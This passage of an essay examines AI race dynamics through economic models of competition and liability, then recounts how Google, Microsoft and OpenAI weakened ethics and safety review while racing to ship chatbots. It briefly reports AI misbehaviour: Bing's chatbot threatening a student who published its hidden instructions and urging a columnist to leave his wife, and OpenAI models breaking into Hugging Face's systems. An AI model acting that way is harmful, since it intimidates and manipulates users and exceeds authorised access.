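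The effect of adding firms is less certain than the effect of having a rival at all. A year before the joint paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, every firm ends up with a usable product, and the chance of catastrophe depends on the firm that has restrained its technology least. With *N* firms, each firm's gain from loosening its restraints is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*². This falls from 0.25 for two firms to 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more firms. The harm a catastrophe does to the firm does not shrink in the same way, so two competitors can be the worst case, and further competitors reduce recklessness.

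The case for merging labs depends on whether the danger comes from the winner alone or from the most reckless lab. Either way, one firm with no rivals takes less risk than two. Polborn also finds that the firm most eager to win determines how much restraint all firms show, and that if a technical lead is decisive enough, they all abandon it even when the prize is tiny compared with the harm.

### Liability and warning incidents

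Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a disaster that hurts everyone equally deters no one, however large it is. In Tan's model, two players, meant mainly to represent the United States and China, decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. It costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The player that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value.

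- The first to deploy expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- The other player expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better than following when *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect a loss.

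As an invented example, suppose the second player gets nothing, *π* is 90%, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. Leading beats following once *V* passes 1.1, but deployment is worthwhile only when *V* is above 12.2. If *D* doubles, the threshold for worthwhile deployment rises to 23.3, while the threshold for leading stays at 1.1.

A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys does not cancel out. Tan calculates that it would have to reach 2*D*, since each of the two players loses *D* in a disaster. No company or country could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. Smaller deposits would still help, mostly against severe accidents that people survive. A player might also choose to forfeit the deposit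 if winning meant total dominance, so Tan would combine liability with sharing the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive almost 48% of the prize.

Tan expects a limited AI disaster to change little unless it leads to new liability rules or prize-sharing, although many people expect it to frighten everyone into cooperating. Tan's reason is that the disaster would only raise everyone's estimate of *D*, which has already cancelled out. It could even speed up the race, because a player that believes it is safer than its rival gains an extra *D* × (*π*_self − *π*_rival) by going first, and this gain grows with *D*. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

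The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of safety. Waiting therefore achieves nothing in Tan's model. If the rival would wait too, deploying now should be compared with both players waiting, and *D* counts in full. A warning can also teach people that AI is less likely to be safe than they thought, and in Tan's formula a lower *π* raises the value at which leading beats following. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is at least a small sign that incidents can slow a lab down.

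### Waiting for a rival to experiment

Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a product that is unsafe with probability *λ*. If a firm releases its product in the first period, both firms learn whether that product is safe. Because AI companies build similar systems, the result is also evidence about the rival's product. The firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. A firm that waits can run a private test, which detects an unsafe product with probability *β*. A firm that releases first with a safe product keeps more than half the market.

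Each firm therefore has a reason to rush, to gain market share, and a reason to let its rival take the risk and follow once the rival's product has proved safe. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms rush when the risk, *λ*, is fairly low. At a higher *λ*, they hold back to learn from each other, even where their joint profits would be greater if both released early. When the risk is higher still, neither firm releases in the first period, which is the right choice. Rushing becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the products become more alike. In some cases, both firms rushing and both firms waiting are stable outcomes, and a firm rushes only because it expects the other to. The economists attribute this to "fear of missing out".

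Their formula for liability is much milder than Tan's. If a disaster does total harm *D*, and consumers gain *C* for every unit of the company's profit, the company should pay

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

If consumers gain three times as much as the company earns, the company receives a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would keep some worthwhile products off the market. Even the right level of liability only aligns the firms' joint interest with society's. Each firm still wants to get ahead of the other, so Choi and colleagues think direct rules such as the EU's AI Act may be necessary.

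Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, which is much more realistic for a faulty chatbot than for a system that has escaped human control. It is therefore a better guide to ordinary product competition, while Tan's model fits a winner-take-all race for AGI.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People who think the United States has no choice but to race often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this description, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

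*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, makes the objection with simple arithmetic. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, doom costs *D*, and whoever builds superintelligence first has a probability *q* of losing control of it. If the rival has paused, building alone pays only when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means that

*q* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above it, a player who is sure the rival will pause also prefers to pause. The race is then a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Both do better with the stag, but each will hunt it only if they trust the other to do the same.

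*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, derives a similar condition for two countries. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*. A country that stays slow while the other accelerates still has a probability *x* of coming first. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, both countries can stay slow because neither would benefit from accelerating alone.

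But both countries accelerating is also stable. Once one speeds up, the other loses *c* whatever it does, so it may as well speed up too. Tan accepts that cooperation can be stable before a race begins, but argues by the same logic that once a race is under way, each player must assume the other is accelerating.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) argues that whether rivals can stop a race depends on how quickly each sees the other stop and whether they trust each other. In its model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Once the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where further progress would not be worth the risk even to a firm whose rival stood still. If each firm finds out only after a delay,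 a firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium when each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

A drawback of better monitoring is that it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

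The objection therefore refutes the claim that rivals who fear a catastrophe are bound to race, but it is weaker when they disagree about the danger. With a threshold of 10%, a lab that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% will build even if it is certain its rival would pause, so a rival that puts the chance at 20% cannot get a joint pause.

The objection also applies only to harms that the company itself would suffer. For harms to outsiders, such as job applicants rejected by biased software, *c* is close to zero and the race is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Changing that would take a law, a fine or angry customers, however much the rivals trusted each other.

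## Google and Microsoft after the release of ChatGPT

In most of these models, a company takes more risk once it has a rival. Google and Microsoft offer a test of this, because both had published AI principles and had staff to apply them before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The test is rough because Google had already lost the two leaders of its ethics research team by February 2021, and Microsoft had cut its ethics team from about 30 people to seven a month before the release.

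### Principles and the people who applied them

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, days after confirming that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, set out seven aims, including avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and called them "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. Google also listed four kinds of AI it would not build: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. It would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

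Most of Pichai's commitments left Google wide discretion. The company would proceed wherever it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the risks, and Pichai did not explain who would enforce this standard. The ban on weapons was one of the few commitments clear enough for an outsider to tell if Google broke it. Another version of the text, Google's *AI Principles*, ended the list of banned uses with a warning that the list "may evolve".

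Two groups at Google worked on ethics. Jen Gennai, who had helped write the principles, founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to check products against them, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. A separate ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, published research.

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's AI rules, and the Ethics and Society team, which included engineers, designers and philosophers, helped product teams follow them. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee recalled that people would read the office's principles and have no idea how they applied to their own product. The Ethics and Society team wrote rules where there were none, and invented a role-playing game in which designers had to imagine the harm their product might do.

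### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and four others wrote a paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The title compares a language model to a parrot because, in the authors' view, it strings words together without understanding them. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised the draft, which described four risks:

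- Training large models takes so much money and electricity that the benefits go mainly to rich organisations, while climate change hurts poor communities most.
- Developers collect more text than anyone can document, so nobody can check it properly for racist or sexist material.
- Companies fund models that manipulate language profitably, at the expense of research into models that might understand it or need less data.
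- Fluent text fools people. In 2017, Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and he was arrested.

All of this was relevant to Google's business. Its search engine already used its language model BERT, and the draft cited an estimate that a single training run of one version of BERT produced about as much carbon dioxide as a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco.

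Google and Gebru agree on much of what happened next. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published the emails in which each side explained itself. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before a conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers then found that it left out newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless she was given the names of everyone consulted and their exact comments. Google accepted what it called her resignation.

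Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had asked more than 30 researchers for comments. At a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper within about a week. She learned the objections only when her own manager read them to her from a confidential document, and she was not allowed to know who had written it. She sent a detailed reply and was again ordered to retract. She told reporters that she had offered to leave after a transition period if Google would not address her concerns (Fortune, 2020). Google ended her employment at once. It also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

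Dean may well be right about the deadline, but his complaint about the missing research is weaker. The draft had 128 references and discussed some work on efficiency and bias, though it argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Authors can usually add missing references, and Bender said she was open to doing so, but Google wanted the paper withdrawn. This doesn't prove that Google was protecting its search business, though it is hard to see why a purely scientific objection would need anonymous reviewers and a retraction.

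More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Mitchell criticised the company in public, and Google locked her accounts for weeks while it investigated her, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of responsible AI and then fired Mitchell. In a statement reported in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused Mitchell of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. The charge, serious if true, was of a different kind from any in Gebru's case. Croak promised to double the size of the ethics team.

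### LaMDA and Bard

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, and they left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. By the time ChatGPT came out, Google had let the public try LaMDA only in a limited demonstration.

Employees later said that Google had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of putting it into search. Axios attributed the restraint at Google and Meta to fear of causing offence or being sued. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have displaced them. Caution carried little commercial risk while no rival had a popular chatbot.

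Google's approach changed within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, gives the fullest account, based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and decided that the public might forgive a flawed product if they called it an experiment. The same month, Gennai told the responsible innovation group that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, where people had aimed for 99%.

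Google then asked employees to try Bard, its new chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers on scuba diving could kill someone. In February 2023 an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

In March, Gennai's reviewers judged Bard too likely to do harm to be released yet. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

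On either account, the reviewers could not stop the launch. If Gennai is right, their objection may have led to the disclaimers and safeguards, but it did not delay the release. Bloomberg's sources may also have been unhappier than most of their colleagues. Some employees thought that Google had checked Bard well enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. It may have been safer, but those chatbots were released in the same rush.

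Bard ran on a lighter version of LaMDA, so in March 2023 Google released to the public much the same technology that it had withheld in 2021 and 2022. Google had added safeguards, but the larger change was that millions of people were now using OpenAI's chatbot. Google's reversal and Gennai's remarks about fairness scores are unusually direct evidence that a competitor's launch lowered a company's standards.

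Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud products, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Yet OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the Responsible Innovation team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard. A team that does many reviews but has little power over a major launch comes close to what Frimpong (2026) calls ethics suppression in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, a term he applies to both Google and Microsoft.

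### Bing and the Ethics and Society team

Microsoft launched a chatbot built on a new OpenAI model in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. Within days, users were posting strange replies from long conversations. The chatbot insulted people, insisted that the year was still 2022, and threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. In a conversation of about two hours with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

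On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty per day, explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model. It loosened the limits a few days later. Defenders of early release could count this as a success, since Microsoft found the fault through public use and contained it in ten days, and it caused more embarrassment than harm. But a few testers could have found the same fault in an afternoon before the launch. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully expected people to chat with a search engine for entertainment.

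Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had been responsible for anticipating such problems. In October 2022 the company moved most of the team's members elsewhere. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained why in a recorded meeting. He said Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were applying very high pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products had already done to society. Montgomery said he probably would not, since the pressures remained the same. He also assured the staff that their team was "evolving" and would not disappear.

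One of the team's last projects, according to Platformer, was a memo on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team found that prompts naming an artist and a medium produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or selling their work through a marketplace when users searched for them. Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Both statements can be true if the changes were smaller than the team wanted.

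On March 6, 2023, the seven remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team. The closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs, but saving money can't have been much of a reason. Seven salaries are trivial compared with the $2 billion a year that Microsoft had told investors it would bring in for each percentage point of the search market it took from Google.

Microsoft publicly thanked the team for its "trailblazing work" and said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft kept the office, and Platformer counted three groups still working on AI risk. In May 2023, Microsoft said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. By headcount, the company had not abandoned ethics, and Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics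 layoffs send a worrying signal*, specifically described the lost team as the central one.

There is a reasonable case for spreading ethics staff among product teams, where they see designs early and don't have to ask for access. But they may then answer to managers with launch dates to meet. Montgomery did argue that spreading the staff out had these benefits, but only after he had told the team that the reason for the move was pressure to ship.

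### Whether the race was the cause

Gebru left Google two years before ChatGPT's release. If Google was willing to override its ethics researchers when no rival was close behind, the race may have given it only a new justification for doing so.

Google was already interested in using language models for search, which is enough to explain why it might have disliked a paper containing public criticism by its own staff. Neither Dean's email nor Gebru's mentions a competitor. OpenAI had opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, but this is weak support for the explanation that Google was responding to a race.

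But the paper that Google blocked in 2020 did not threaten to delay a product, and Google kept LaMDA from the public for two more years. Google was willing to override critics before the race began, but it showed a willingness to launch a chatbot that its own reviewers thought unready only afterwards. The earlier dispute is therefore strong evidence against the idea that competition explains every defeat of ethics staff, but very weak evidence against the narrower claim that competition brought Bard's release forward.

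The dispute may also have made the later rush easier. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who later joined Gebru's institute, described the period after the firings as "a scary time", because ethics staff are hired to say when a product is not ready. By 2023, ethics employees were telling Bloomberg that speaking up was futile. Some objections to Bard probably never reached a reviewer, though nobody can know how many.

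The sudden arrival of a competitor explains Google's haste better than Microsoft's. Montgomery described the pressure at Microsoft in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft was hurrying because it had privileged access to OpenAI's models and a chance to take search revenue from a much larger rival, whereas Google was reacting to a threat. The internal remarks from both companies are about customers, market share and speed, and none of them is about AGI. For the winter of 2022 to 2023, ordinary product competition explains the evidence better than a belief that the first company to build AGI would win everything.

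### Google's commitments since Bard

Google has reorganised its reviewers several times since then. In January 2024 Gennai left her post, and about 90% of the Responsible Innovation team moved to the trust and safety department, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form, but gave no details.

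That April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also said that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features. If enforced, these would improve on the voluntary reviews of 2023. In the same message, he told employees that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues.

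In February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance, from its AI Principles. In a blog post defending the change, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together. The new principles still referred to international law and human rights, but Google would now weigh the benefits and risks of such uses instead of ruling them out.

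In April 2026, news organisations reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" on classified work. Alexander Turner, a researcher who had campaigned inside DeepMind against such a deal, resigned over it. His account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), is partisan but quotes the reported terms at length. By his account, the contract states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

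About 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed those lines, and more than 600 later asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Employee protests had helped end the drone contract in 2018, and some Pentagon officials still worried in March 2026 that Google might back out again, but this time it signed. However, Google did withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after its entry had advanced.

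Hassabis and Manyika attributed this change to rivalry between states, which is the most natural explanation. It is also convenient for Google, because the government was pressing AI companies to accept such terms and Google sells a lot of computing to government agencies. National advantage and sales were both reasons to make the deal, and neither has much to do with beating OpenAI to AGI. It is impossible to tell from the deal which of the two mattered more.

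Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, as its most capable model, but published its model card about three weeks later. Labs usually publish such a card, also called a system card, when they release a model, to report how they tested it and what they found. Outside experts complained that the first version of Google's card contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google had promised governments in 2023 and 2024 that it would report publicly on its models' risks. It said that the first release was experimental, an excuse it had also made for Bard's faults in 2023, and that it had tested the model for safety. That may be true, but people were already using the model, and a card is meant to let outsiders check.

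Google has more elaborate formal commitments in 2026 than it did when it launched Bard. DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024, and Owen Larter, its head of frontier policy, told Hindustan Times in *AI governance is never a solved problem* that the company keeps revising it. Google's February 2026 progress report on responsible AI described "rigorous testing" of Gemini 3 and called the AI Principles its "north star standards", according to PC Gamer's *There is no finish line in responsible AI*. Neither statement shows how often a reviewer has delayed a launch.

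The pressure to ship has increased as well. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, described a lab in difficulty in August 2026, the month Hassabis stopped running DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the mission to build AI responsibly would not change, but that the lab had to move with "absolute intention and velocity" on its way to AGI. Kavukcuoglu connected speed with AGI, which Google executives had not done in 2023.

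Later that month, Google decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including whether it could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some employees feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models.

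Reviewers who don't report to the people building a model can be more independent of them. But global affairs has its own interest in how Google's risks look to governments, and Pichai argued in 2024 that responsibility staff work better close to the models. Google has also had reviewers in global affairs before, on the Responsible Innovation team, which was part of that department when Google broke it up in January 2024. The team's reviewers had thought Bard was not ready.

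## OpenAI's change from research charity to product company

Unlike Google and Microsoft, which were businesses long before the race began, OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. In its early years it adopted rules meant to let it refuse to race. It then needed billions of dollars, and raising the money changed who could refuse and what the consequences would be.

### The promise in the Charter

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

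OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this amounts to having zero enmity towards any rival that OpenAI trusts, so OpenAI would have no reason to cut safety to beat that rival.

But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and how close it was to AGI, and the Charter gave outsiders no way to challenge that judgement. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This belief that it had to lead would make it hard for OpenAI to conclude that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy.

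### Capped returns and Microsoft's money

Cutting-edge AI research cost far more than OpenAI's donors were giving. Co-founder Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and then stopped funding it, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI (2019) then announced a for-profit company under the charity's control, because it expected to spend billions on computing and staff and knew of no existing legal structure that suited its needs.

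Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the charity. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return $1 billion before the limit applied. TechCrunch reported worries that OpenAI would end up like any other AI start-up.

OpenAI later explained that the cap was also a safety measure, since investors with unlimited upside might push the company to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose the investors with $10 million at stake can choose between a careful release that brings them $1 billion for certain and a rushed one with an even chance of $10 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the rushed release is worth $5 billion to them on average, so they should prefer it. With the cap, it is worth $500 million, so they should prefer the careful one. But the cap changes nothing when both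 options pay less than 100 times the investment, and very few companies pay that much.

OpenAI also limited its investors' influence. Investors signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI was working only on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to decide how to make a return after it had built safe AGI.

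Fifteen months later, OpenAI began selling outside developers access to its models. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. In return, it received a share of future profits but no seat on the charity's board. The charity's own reported spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

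Greg Brockman, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, defended the changes in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before Astra's release in September 2026. He said that the mission had never changed, that no existing corporate structure fully fitted it, and that he saw no other way OpenAI could have got to where it is. He is probably right that donations would never have paid for 100,000 GPUs. That is a good argument for raising capital, but it does not justify every later change in the terms. Brockman also has a financial interest in the matter, since his stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion.

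### The board fires Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board used its strongest power and fired Altman as chief executive. It was down to six directors by then, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. Sutskever sided with the three outside directors, who were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

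The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company. Over the weekend, the board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Altman. Late on Sunday, according to Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, Satya Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

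The people involved still disagree about why the board acted. Many of them testified in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the reason was a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause", Fortune (2026) reported. She first heard of ChatGPT's release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley described growing doubts about whether the charity's board was really overseeing the business, Piedmont Exedra reported.

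Some of the complaints concerned safety reviews. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed approval from the deployment safety board, an internal group that assessed risky releases, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the directors had also taken the deployment of GPT-4 in India as a warning sign. Microsoft had tested the model there before the deployment safety board approved it.

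Quartz (2026) reported that Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board gave little reason for it beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Brockman told Stratechery that interpersonal tensions had built up because OpenAI had not dealt with them early enough, and he saw no direct link to ChatGPT's success. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

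These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In none of them did the board fire Altman to stop a particular dangerous release. But directors need reliable information from the chief executive to judge whether any release is safe, so the dispute over candour was also about oversight. On ChatGPT, Altman has a partial excuse. By Brockman's account, OpenAI paid about 200 people to test it, then launched it as a low-key research preview and did not expect a hit, so it may not have seemed worth reporting. Murati's allegation is more serious because it concerns the procedure through which staff could object. The verdict did not resolve these questions, because the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

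The directors had the legal right to fire Altman but could not make their decision last, because the staff could move to Microsoft, an investor with no vote on the board. Employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Some people who wanted Altman back did not approve of his conduct. Murati supported his return because she thought the company might otherwise fall apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury that she signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety than OpenAI did.

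### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have it do most of the remaining work, which would take a lot of chips.

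That December, the team published an experiment on a small version of a problem people may one day face, supervising models more capable than themselves. The team used a weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2, to label the training examples for GPT-4. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but fell well short of what it could do with correct labels.

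Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI had apparently never specified how it would count the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of its 2023 capacity every year, or a fifth spread over four years, which is 5% a year. Because the promise was based on 2023 capacity, even the full 20% would fall to 5% of the total if OpenAI's capacity grew fourfold.

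Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024, the day after OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model, and Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its members among other research groups, which it described as integrating the work more deeply. In a series of posts explaining his resignation, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, that he wanted far more effort to go into security, monitoring and preparing for the next models, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

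Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, two weeks later, so he soon stopped being a neutral observer. But Altman agreed with him that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and Fortune's sources supported the complaint about chips. An executive short of chips could reasonably have thought that testing the next product did more for safety than research on systems that did not exist yet, but that would have been a reason not to make the promise. OpenAI could keep giving the chips to others without formally overruling the Superalignment team, which had no way to enforce its claim.

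OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. Superalignment was the first, and the others were AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The count alone is weak evidence that OpenAI reduced its safety work, because a company can close a team and continue its work.

### Less time for testing

Brockman recalled that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI then waited six months before launching it. OpenAI moved faster with GPT-4o, the model behind many later complaints of harm to ChatGPT users. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests began, and that the team responsible for catastrophic risks had to squeeze its tests into a single week. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

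OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them and OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days and reported that executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI presented it on May 13, 2024, the day before the conference opened.

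In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that used to take months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", and OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

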